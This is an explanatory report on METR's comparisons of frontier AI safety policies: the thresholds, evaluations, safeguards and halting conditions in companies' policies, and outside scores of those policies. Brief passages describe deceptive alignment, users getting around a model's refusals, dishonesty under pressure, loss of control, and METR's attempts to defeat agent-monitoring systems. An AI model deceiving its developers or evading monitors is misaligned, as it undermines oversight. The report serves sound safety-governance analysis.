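# METR's analyses of frontier AI safety policies

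## Frontier safety policies and METR's list of who has published one

A frontier safety policy sets out how an AI company will test its most capable models for severe risks and how it will limit those risks. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared these policies since August 2024 in a report that it has updated three times. It also keeps a public list of the companies that have published such a policy.

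Companies began writing these policies voluntarily, and each wrote its own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the latest edition of the comparison, defines such a policy as a protocol for keeping the risks of state-of-the-art models "at an acceptable level". Each company largely decides what counts as acceptable, so it is useful to know how concrete the commitments are, whether they can be compared across companies, and whether breaking them has consequences.

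### How a policy is supposed to work

Most of the policies follow the same line of reasoning, which starts with a threat model, meaning a plausible route by which an AI model could lead to severe harm. The usual example is a biological weapon. A person with some scientific training but no weapons expertise might get a model to guide them through making a pathogen.

The company then picks a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that route becomes dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, as excerpted by METR, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company runs evaluations to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic measured how much Claude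 3.7 Sonnet helped novices and how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

If the model crosses the threshold, the safeguards have to be ready. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the essay that set out the general idea, describes two safeguards for the bioweapons case. The developer should be able to prevent anyone using the model, inside or outside the company, from getting weapons help from it. The developer should also be able to prevent theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief could run the model without any of the developer's restrictions.

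If a safeguard isn't ready, the company halts deployment or further development, depending on which safeguard is missing. If it can't prevent misuse, it would not deploy the model, even internally. If it can't protect the weights, it would secure them as well as it could and stop developing further models with such abilities until its security was adequate.

METR hoped this if-then form would appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry. The two groups would not have to settle their disagreement first, because development would stop if dangerous abilities appeared and continue otherwise. This depends on tests that work. METR called the science of such evaluations very new and was not sure that anyone could build tests that catch the early signs without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient,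 and after feedback from readers it edited the essay in October 2023 to make clear that it did not intend these policies as a substitute for regulation.

### METR's part in the idea, and its ties to the companies

METR dates the idea to its own work in 2023. Anthropic published its policy first, on 19 September 2023, and METR, then called ARC Evals and still part of the Alignment Research Center, published its essay a week later. But in announcing the policy, Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals for help in designing its evaluation procedures and recognised the group's leadership in "originating and spearheading" the broader framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* places the commitments "in the spirit of" a framework that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing.

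That first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Higher levels carried stricter requirements. Anthropic said it would have to pause training temporarily if its models improved faster than its ability to meet those requirements.

In its 2023 essay, METR also predicted that within a few months more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy, and that third parties would then compare and criticise these policies. OpenAI published a beta version of its framework that December. METR became one of the third parties comparing the policies.

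METR is therefore describing policies that derive from its own proposal, and it helped to shape one of them. It has also piloted risk assessments with five companies on its list, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access to models and free usage. It offers support to companies that are exploring a policy and has written example drafts, which it describes as illustrative and not as recommendations.

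METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. Its rule on employee donations used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", giving as examples its free model access and its willingness at the time to take donations, within limits, from individual lab employees.

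According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, after METR had reviewed several of its Risk Reports over the previous year. METR will publish the results of its assessments.

These ties give little reason to doubt the list, since anyone can follow a link and see whether a document exists. They matter more for judgements about what a policy contains, such as whether a vague sentence counts as a commitment to halt. METR avoids the most awkward of these judgements by not grading the policies, but it still has to make some of them.

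### The Seoul commitments

For eight months after Anthropic's announcement, publishing a policy was something a company did on its own initiative. That changed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and, with them, to publish a safety framework. The commitments are voluntary. The full text has three intended outcomes, according to the summary in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The first edition of the comparison, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), reproduces four undertakings from it:

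1. Assess the risks of frontier models across their life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.
3. Explain how the company will choose and apply measures that keep risks within those thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.
4. Set out explicit processes for a model that meets or exceeds the thresholds. The company would develop and deploy further only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below them. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

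These four are close to what METR's 2023 essay asked for, which was limits, protections, evaluation and a planned response. The essay also asked for accountability, meaning ways for outsiders to check that a company does what it promised, which the four do not include. The four also don't set any threshold, so two companies could both honour them while using quite different thresholds.

Of the sixteen signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies, and Google DeepMind's was four days old. An update of 7 February 2025 to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added more organisations. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, the coding-model company Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, which brought the total to twenty.

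### Who had published by December 2025

In August 2024 METR still counted only three detailed policies, with Magic's in a footnote. Most of the others came early the next year. Meta's framework is dated 3 February 2025 and Microsoft's 8 February, just before a follow-up summit in Paris. METR's *Updates* show that it first posted its list on 8 February, with eight companies in the announcement. There were twelve policies by the March edition, METR's *Common Elements* (2025), and still twelve in December.

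As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies that had published a policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six signatories of the Seoul commitments had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

METR put the remaining two companies, IBM and Samsung, which had each published something, in a separate note. It wrote that IBM had described how it already governs AI but had not published a framework "for managing severe AI risks". It wrote only that Samsung had published an "on-device AI Safety Framework". METR does not explain the objection, but presumably it is that a framework for AI running on a phone or an appliance is not about the most capable models.

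Judging from these two cases, METR lists a document only if it is meant as a framework for managing severe risks from advanced models, not as a general account of good practice.

The test for inclusion is not demanding, though. Cohere passed it with a framework whose threat models, in METR's summary, are malicious uses such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs such as illegal discrimination and insecure code. METR notes that Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks emphasise risks in particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophic risks. It also finds capability thresholds, which were central to the original idea, in only nine of the twelve policies. The list therefore counts companies that have published a document with roughly the right purpose, whether or not they have adopted the scheme METR proposed in 2023.

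METR writes that listing the policies "should not be considered an endorsement of their substance", and it hopes that making them accessible will lead to more comparison and critique.

The count also covers only the twenty Seoul signatories, made up of twelve publishers, six non-publishers and the two special cases. It leaves out companies that neither signed nor published a framework, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine AI companies, found no published framework at either, although both had signed a Chinese set of safety commitments. The number of major developers without a framework is therefore larger than six, which counts only the companies that promised one and had not delivered it.

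The list gives each policy's title, date and version number, if it has one, and links to the document. It also links to superseded versions. A copy from 20 March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, has five versions of Anthropic's policy going back to September 2023, three of Google DeepMind's and two of OpenAI's. These older versions may be the most useful part of the list, because readers can compare them with the current text to see which promises a company has dropped.

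That March copy still lists Meta's framework under its original date of February 2025, but the Future of Life Institute found a version 1.1 from July 2025.

### What changed in 2026

The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five had a framework, and all five were already on METR's list. Mistral and Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, still had none. The institute did not assess 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax or the Technology Innovation Institute, so METR's December 2025 list is the better guide for those four, though it is a year old.

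Most of the movement was among companies that already had a policy.

| Company | Policy in METR's December 2025 comparison | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Versions 3.0 to 3.4, all in 2026; separate Frontier Compliance Framework |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Separate Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
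| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework |

Anthropic has issued new versions unusually quickly, with four between September 2023 and May 2025 and five more in 2026. METR had listed the newest by November. Google DeepMind made one small change, which it records in *The Frontier Safety Framework*.

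Separate compliance documents are new, and they complicate the count of published policies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The website TensorFeed reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each responded by writing a second document for legal compliance and keeping the older policy as a voluntary one that they can revise at will. xAI's newer framework is also meant to comply with the law, according to Longterm Wiki's *xAI*. When METR began comparing policies, each company had at most one document. Anthropic's commitments are now spread across two, which differ in legal force. By March 2026, METR's list included Anthropic's compliance framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

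It is less clear whether METR still names the signatories that have published nothing. The December 2025 list named them under a separate heading, but there is no firm sign of that section in the 2026 versions of the page. If METR has dropped it, the list has lost its only source of public pressure, since it would now just omit a company that breaks its Seoul promise.

METR's comparison of the policies is less current than its list. The last edition came out on 9 December 2025, so its analysis of Anthropic still relies on version 2.2 of the company's policy, which Anthropic has since updated five times. Much of what METR has published about these companies since that edition consists of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, evaluations of new models before their release, and attempts to defeat the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents.

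## How METR compares the policies across nine elements

METR's comparison consists mostly of quotations. METR collects the policies that companies have published and groups their passages on each topic, such as protecting model weights, under one heading, usually with page numbers. Since March 2025 it has also included a table showing which policies contain each of nine elements. In December 2025 it added passages from two sets of rules, SB 53 and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, below the company excerpts. The Code sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act.

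All of this is published text, so the comparison covers what the companies have written and not what they have done.

For the first edition, METR drew its list of elements from the themes shared by the three detailed policies that existed in August 2024, which were from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In March 2025, it checked whether nine newer policies had the same elements. The original three policies were therefore certain to contain every element, while for the other nine companies the table shows how closely their policies resemble those three. If all three had left out something important, METR's list would probably leave it out too.

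### The nine elements

METR defines the elements roughly as follows:

1. Capability thresholds are the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards.
2. Model weight security covers the measures that keep unauthorised people away from the weights.
3. Deployment mitigations are limits on access, or changes to the model itself, that prevent unauthorised use of its dangerous abilities. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one example.
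4. Conditions for halting deployment are commitments to stop deploying a model if dangerous abilities emerge before adequate safeguards are in place.
5. Conditions for halting development are commitments to stop developing a model in the same circumstances.
6. Capability elicitation is the intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate what they can do.
7. Evaluation timing and frequency means a concrete timeline for when and how often the company tests its models, for example during training and before and after deployment.
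8. Accountability is the intention to set up internal and external oversight of how well the company carries out its policy.
9. Updating is the intention to revise the policy periodically, with a procedure for doing so.

Some of these definitions are stricter than others. METR asks for a commitment under the two halting elements, but only an intention under elicitation, accountability and updating. It also doesn't specify how much a company must write for an element to count as present.

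Judging from the excerpts, METR seems to mark an element as present if the policy merely addresses the topic. For example, it marks both accountability and updating as present for Naver, the South Korean internet company. METR's definition of accountability mentions both internal and external oversight, but the passage it quotes from Naver lists only internal bodies: a centre for discussing risks, a working group and the board. On updating, Naver writes that it will continuously update its framework to keep up with changing environments, but the excerpt contains no procedure for doing so.

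### Four editions in sixteen months

The August 2024 edition covered three companies and eight components. METR called the first component "covered threat models" but defined it in terms of thresholds, and it treated halting as a single component. All three policies had all eight components, so the edition did not need a table showing which policies had which components, and it did not include one.

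METR revised the document in November 2024 without adding a company or a component. The main change was to replace the excerpts from Anthropic's policy, which the company had rewritten in October. For example, the new policy no longer automatically required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and sustain its own operations. That ability would instead prompt more testing and faster preparation.

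In August, METR wrote that language models did not help with biological weapons substantially more than a search engine would. In the November edition, METR removed that statement and cited OpenAI's finding that two of its new models, o1-preview and o1-mini, could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats, which put them at "medium" risk on OpenAI's scale.

By March 2025 there were twelve policies, and METR had renamed its first heading "capability thresholds" and given threat models their own table. It had also split halting into deployment and development, which increased the number of components from eight to nine.

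METR's 2023 essay had already distinguished halting deployment to prevent misuse from halting development to prevent theft of the weights. Another reason to halt development, METR adds, is that developers can catch some problems only during training. Its example is deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' aims while they are watching but secretly pursues others.

In March, METR found conditions for halting both deployment and development in six policies. Naver and Amazon had conditions only for halting deployment, and Magic had them only for halting development. Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA had neither. Under the single heading used in 2024, Amazon and Magic would have looked alike.

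The December 2025 edition kept the same twelve companies and nine elements. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had issued new texts since March, so METR replaced their excerpts. METR also added legal passages, quoting the Code of Practice under all nine elements and SB 53 under every element except elicitation and halting development.

### The counts, and what changed between March and December

The table gives the number of policies, out of twelve, in which METR found each element.

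| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | None |
| Model weight security | 11 | 11 | None |
| Deployment mitigations | 11 | 12 | Cohere added |
| Halting deployment | 8 | 9 | xAI added |
| Halting development | 7 | 8 | NVIDIA added |
| Capability elicitation | 7 | 7 | None |
| Evaluation timing and frequency | 9 | 9 | Meta added, xAI removed |
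| Accountability | 10 | 12 | xAI and NVIDIA added |
| Updating | 12 | 12 | None |

Four totals rose over those nine months, and none fell. Most of the new marks probably did not come from companies strengthening their policies.

Cohere's new mark for deployment mitigations is based on a table row on page 13 of its framework, which lists blocklists, classifiers and human review as ways to catch unsafe outputs. In December, METR's list of policies gave a "last updated" date only for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, so it recorded no new version from Cohere. METR's other excerpts from Cohere, including their page numbers, are also the same in both editions. The row was presumably there in March, and METR either missed it or didn't think it counted.

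NVIDIA gained two marks in the same way. For halting development, METR now quotes a sentence on page 14 of NVIDIA's document that mentions mechanisms to pause development "when necessary". For accountability, it quotes the passage after that sentence, which covers which teams manage risk and how they talk to engineers. The list showed no update for NVIDIA either, and the excerpts METR used in March are unchanged.

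METR newly credited Meta with evaluation timing based on a passage about testing a first checkpoint (an early saved version of a model) and testing further if the results call for it. Meta's case is slightly less clear because METR's list missed version 1.1 of its framework, from July 2025. But METR seems to have used the original version for its comparison too, since its December edition still quotes Meta's statement that this is "the first iteration" of the framework and cites the same page for it as before.

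The last case is xAI, whose text did change. In March, METR used a draft dated February 2025, in which the thresholds had "X%" and a possible figure in brackets instead of final percentages. xAI wrote that it expected the draft to apply to future models "not currently in development". The later version gives figures. For example, xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. METR now counts this as a condition for halting deployment, which the change in wording justifies.

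It is harder to tell what caused the other two changes for xAI. Under accountability, METR now quotes a passage about assigning "risk owners", but it quoted nothing from the draft there, so the excerpts don't show whether the passage is new. Under evaluation timing, METR had quoted xAI's intention to test future models before public deployment, but in December it quoted nothing. xAI may have cut the sentence, or METR may have decided that it wasn't a timeline.

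METR added six marks and removed one, and four of the six went to documents that had apparently not changed. NVIDIA's count rose from three elements to five, apparently without any change to its text. The higher counts are mostly evidence that METR read the policies more generously, or more carefully, the second time.

More importantly, a policy could change substantially without its marks changing. OpenAI completely rewrote its policy between the March and December editions and kept all nine marks. Under halting deployment, the March excerpt prohibits deploying any model whose risk score is above "medium" after safeguards. In the December excerpts, an advisory group can recommend better safeguards, but company leaders make the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. METR counts both versions as having a condition for halting deployment.

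### METR's conclusion and its caveats

METR concludes that many of the elements it identified in August 2024 "still hold" despite the addition of nine policies. Its table supports this. METR drew the list from three other policies, and the nine added ones together had 57 of a possible 81 elements in March and 62 in December.

By December METR had found all nine elements at Microsoft, G42 and Meta, but only five at Naver and NVIDIA and four at Cohere. METR's conclusion understates these differences and is best read as a description of a typical policy. METR writes that "nearly every policy" describes capability thresholds, but only nine of the twelve do. It also writes that the frameworks commit to halting development or deployment if safeguards fall short, although it found no such condition at Cohere. It used the same wording in March, when three companies had no condition for halting either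 one.

METR attaches several caveats to the December edition. The report is descriptive and does not contain METR's recommendations. A gap between a company's policy and the legal passages does not necessarily mean that the company is breaking a rule, and METR gives four possible reasons:

- METR may have overlooked a relevant passage.
- The company may fall outside the scope of the rule.
- The requirement may not be in force yet.
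- The company may keep its compliance documents separately.

The new marks for Cohere and NVIDIA suggest that METR was right to admit it might have overlooked something. Separate compliance documents have also become a bigger issue since December 2025, because Anthropic and OpenAI now have them. METR also says that some companies may cover parts of accountability, such as internal governance, in other policies. A blank in the table therefore means only that METR did not find the element in one document, and the company may still have the practice.

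### What "present" leaves out

METR marks an element as "present" whether the commitment is strong or weak. On updating, Microsoft writes that it will explicitly discuss how to improve its framework every six months, while Naver promises only to keep up with change. Magic's passage on updating counts the same as Microsoft's, even though it includes the possibility of weakening the rules. It would allow Magic to raise the threshold at which its commitments take effect if evidence emerges that more capable models are safe, which may be sensible.

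The mark also doesn't show that a commitment is in operation. In March, xAI's draft received five marks even though it applied to no existing model. METR notes that some companies that had not yet trained a frontier model, such as Magic and G42, had committed to intensive testing only for models that came close to frontier performance. Such a company could follow its policy fully without running most of the tests.

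In this comparison, METR does not check whether companies followed their policies. Doing so would require records of a company's tests, the safeguards it had at the time and who approved the release, and the policies do not contain these records.

For these reasons, adding up the marks would produce a bad league table, and METR doesn't do it.

METR's inventory quotes the policy passages behind its marks, usually with page references, so readers can check the marks and disagree with them, which they couldn't do from the counts alone.

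Comparing the policies can also raise questions that are hard to see from a single policy. Magic and xAI both have capability thresholds, but METR found no stated intention at either company to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. METR warns that without such an effort, tests may significantly underestimate what a model can do. For example, a model trained to refuse harmful requests may do badly on a test and still give the same help to someone who finds a way around the refusals. A company that tested the model only in its ordinary form could wrongly conclude that it was below the threshold. METR's table doesn't show whether Magic or xAI would make that mistake.

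## How specific and comparable the thresholds, tests and safeguards are

Only the wording of the policies shows how much they differ. Biological weapons are the best topic for comparison because every company on METR's list except Cohere covers them in some form.

### Six thresholds for biological weapons

The table shows six companies' thresholds as METR excerpted them in December 2025. Most apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic and xAI have since replaced the documents that contained their thresholds.

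| Company and threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with what | What crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not stated in the passage quoted | Significant help to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat |
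| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios |
| Microsoft, High | PhD-level experts, or people of medium skill | Not stated at this level | Meaningful help with a novel threat (experts) or a known one (medium skill) |
| Amazon, Critical Capability Threshold | People who are not subject experts | Other publicly available research and tools | Expert-level instruction that enables them to reliably produce and deploy a weapon |
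| xAI, deployment criterion | Not stated | None | Answering 1 in 20 or more restricted biology and chemistry questions |

The difference in baselines probably matters most. Suppose a new model helps a biology graduate far more than the internet of 2021 could, but only slightly more than chatbots already available to anyone. OpenAI would count the whole improvement over the 2021 internet, while Amazon might count only the small gain over those chatbots, since its wording seems to allow rival chatbots as "existing tools". If so, Amazon's threshold becomes harder to cross each time another company releases a better model.

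There is a reasonable argument for a moving baseline, because a model adds little danger if it only repeats what people can get elsewhere. But in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI assessment of the same twelve policies, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that when companies measure risk against their competitors, one company's lower standards also lower the baseline for the rest. One of their examples is Meta, whose most serious threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

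Anthropic's baseline is harder to determine. In March 2025, METR quoted a longer version of CBRN-3 that compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, for attackers with funding, up to a year and no initial specialised expertise. The December excerpt omits these details, but it comes from a different page of the policy, so Anthropic may not have dropped the baseline. The longer version also covered help with obtaining, producing "or" deploying a weapon, while the shorter one has "and". A model that could help someone make a weapon but not release it would therefore cross the threshold in the longer version but arguably not in the shorter one.

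The companies' thresholds also differ in which users they cover. Microsoft's High level includes giving a PhD-level expert meaningful help with a novel threat. OpenAI's High level also included helping experts develop novel threats until the 2025 rewrite, which limited it to novices and known threats. OpenAI now covers experts only at its Critical level, and only if the novel threat is "highly dangerous".

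Google DeepMind has changed the wording of its thresholds in each edition METR has excerpted since 2024. In METR's August 2024 edition, the company had separate thresholds for helping amateurs and helping experts. By March 2025 it had a single threshold, for significantly assisting a low-resourced actor with "dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increasing the ability to cause a mass casualty event. The December version refers to expected harm in reference scenarios. Expected harm is arguably the right quantity, because it accounts for both the likelihood and severity of an attack. But an outsider can't apply the threshold without knowing the scenarios, and the passage METR quotes doesn't describe them. Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's score for this change.

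### Numbers that are precise but weak

xAI's limit looks like the most exact of the six, but it measures something else. The other five companies ask what a model could help someone do. xAI asks how often its model answers questions that it is supposed to refuse. A model could know how to make a pathogen and still pass, provided that it refused often enough.

Refusals matter because they affect what ordinary users can get, but they offer little protection once someone steals the weights. The limit also isn't very strict, since someone who asked a model just under it twenty different restricted questions would get about one answer on average.

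xAI's February 2025 draft came closer to measuring capability. It proposed tests of biological knowledge with example limits, such as 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test, on which expert virologists averaged 22.1%. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI removed the draft's capability thresholds from the final version in August 2025, a month after it had released Grok 4, a model that exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

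The other number in xAI's policy is weaker still. For the risk of losing control of a model, xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Anyone can check whether a model meets this limit, but a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would pass. Honesty under pressure is also only one small part of what determines whether people can control a model.

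Google DeepMind removed the number from its threshold for automated AI research. The first version gave the example of speeding up algorithmic progress "by 3X". The March 2025 excerpt gave the example of AI progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate. These figures refer to slightly different things, so the change did not simply make the limit stricter. By December, the wording was just "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is vaguer.

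The change of verb may matter more than the missing number. The 2024 threshold applied to a model that "could" significantly accelerate AI research, and the March 2025 threshold applied to one that "can or has been used" to do so. The December version applies only to a model that "has been used" this way. Read literally, this wording means that a model crosses the threshold only after the acceleration has happened.

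OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement shows one way to avoid this problem. A model reaches it by producing a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The leading indicator is less exact but could give some warning.

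### Which risks the policies cover

METR names biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the most common threat models. Its December table lists some form of biological risk for eleven companies and cyberattacks for ten, but automated AI research for only six: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta treats automated AI research as something that could make other dangers worse, not as a separate threat model.

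Policies that share an entry in the table can still differ. METR lists cyber operations for Anthropic, but version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no threshold for them. Anthropic had listed them among abilities that needed more investigation, and it argued that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary because defenders could use the same abilities.

The policies are much less consistent in covering risks that come from the model itself. Naver and xAI cover loss of control, and Google DeepMind covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind calls its misalignment levels illustrative, and Stelling and colleagues note that it sets no explicit criteria for acceptable risk for them. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation.

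METR's March table listed four risks for OpenAI: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. In December there were three: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had moved nuclear and radiological weapons, along with models that replicate themselves, to a set of "research categories" without thresholds. It had also dropped persuasion, while Google DeepMind added a similar risk, harmful manipulation, over the same nine months.

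A company can have good reasons to leave a risk out. Cohere excludes several risks, including self-replication, because it says studies of their likelihood are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Most companies don't give reasons. Stelling and colleagues scored only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 above 10% for explaining what they had excluded.

### When companies test, and how hard they try

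A threshold is useful only if the company tests the model in time. Four of the policies have fairly specific triggers:

- Anthropic ran a full evaluation if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully evaluated. This meant a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements.
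- Naver aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold.
- Microsoft runs a first round of tests during and after initial training and before deployment, and repeats them at least every six months.
- Magic acts when a model scores more than 50% on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability.

Anthropic's factor of four and Naver's factor of six are not directly comparable because the first refers to effective compute and the second to performance. Magic's trigger, by contrast, is a deadline for preparing tests. Once it is crossed, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before much further development. Programming ability is a sensible early sign for a company that makes coding models, but it is a poor indicator of a model's biological capabilities.

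Other companies leave more to judgement. Google DeepMind assesses a new model before its first external deployment, and assesses later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities". G42 can rely on someone else's tests. If its model does worse on public benchmarks than an outside model known to be below a threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below that threshold too.

METR found that nine of the twelve policies cover evaluation timing. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve at 10% or less for their commitments on how often to test, compared with 100% for Anthropic and 90% for Naver. At least four of the nine policies METR counted therefore contain almost nothing about testing frequency.

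Elicitation promises also vary in how specific they are. OpenAI gives the most detail. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic promised to test models without the safety training that might hide an ability, and to do at least basic fine-tuning. Microsoft matches its effort to the resources real attackers would have. Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" but doesn't explain what they involve in the passage METR quotes.

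These differences make thresholds harder to compare even where the wording is similar, because two companies could give the same model different results.

### Protecting the weights and the deployed model

Google DeepMind has the clearest security targets, which it takes from RAND, a research organisation that ranks security by the kind of attacker it should stop. For models that reach its biological, cyber or manipulation thresholds, Google DeepMind recommends level 2, which should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. For a model that substantially speeds up AI research, it recommends level 3, which is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. For a model that could fully automate the work of a research team, it recommends level 4, which should stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. Google DeepMind says the whole field must adopt level 4,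 so it doesn't promise to reach it alone.

The levels name attackers, so readers can compare them with other policies. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, the first upgrade that its thresholds could trigger, covered attacks by organised cybercrime groups, employees and state programmes that use untargeted techniques. On paper, this is more demanding than the level 2 that Google DeepMind recommends for biological risks.

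Meta made a much looser promise in a framework it has since replaced. For its most dangerous models, it would restrict access to a small number of experts and prevent theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The last two words would let Meta cite cost as a reason for weaker security, and the passage sets no minimum.

A company can also be specific about its methods without saying how well they must work. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon, which names its encryption standards and requires hardware security tokens, their highest score for security measures, 74%. OpenAI lists security practices too, but it scored only 10% for its security target because it doesn't state how much protection is enough. xAI, by contrast, claims to have security that would stop a "motivated non-state actor" but doesn't describe that security.

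Targets for safeguards against misuse are weaker. Microsoft promises to reduce a model's risk to medium, which it defines as giving some help to an existing expert with a known threat. Meta promised "moderate levels" of risk, but Stelling and colleagues criticize it for never defining "moderate". OpenAI commits to choosing an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, but the excerpt contains no figures.

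Stelling and colleagues conclude that no company sets a measurable target here, such as a refusal rate above 99%. This seems a little unfair to xAI, whose limit of 1 in 20 is the same type of target, though much laxer. Presumably they counted it as a measure of risk instead.

### How outside assessors scored the policies

METR observes that "each policy is unique" and that there is no consensus on what makes a level of risk acceptable. Stelling and colleagues went further and scored the policies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each policy from 0% to 100% on each criterion and gave lower marks to phrases like "we may consider" than to firm commitments.

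Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the authors chose an aspirational benchmark that AI companies have had little time to meet. Scoring also involves judgement, so small gaps, such as the one between Meta's 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, don't mean much. The authors disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

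A company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from the twelve companies' policies would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve their written policies a lot by copying from their competitors.

The combined score for governance is 75%, against a median of 20%. It is only 39% for risk analysis, the group that includes thresholds, against a median of 17%. Companies can copy banks' use of board committees and auditors, but nobody has yet written a very good AI risk threshold for them to follow.

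No company states what probability of disaster it would tolerate, even when its definition of harm is unusually concrete. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figures are more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

The Future of Life Institute reached a similar ranking in July 2026, using newer documents. Its panel gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the institute's four indicators have almost the same names as the four groups used by Stelling and colleagues. The institute recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable.

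### Whether thresholds should be numbers

Microsoft argues in its policy that qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts" while understanding of these risks is still developing. The low combined score for risk analysis gives this argument some support. A benchmark score measures danger only indirectly, and xAI's dishonesty limit suggests that demanding numbers can lead to poor thresholds.

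When thresholds are vague, outsiders can't tell when a model has crossed them. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collects earlier criticisms of the policies, including that observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance". OpenAI has since rewritten that threshold, but it still depends on the word "meaningful". The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that many frameworks don't explicitly link a model's capabilities to their potential real-world impact.

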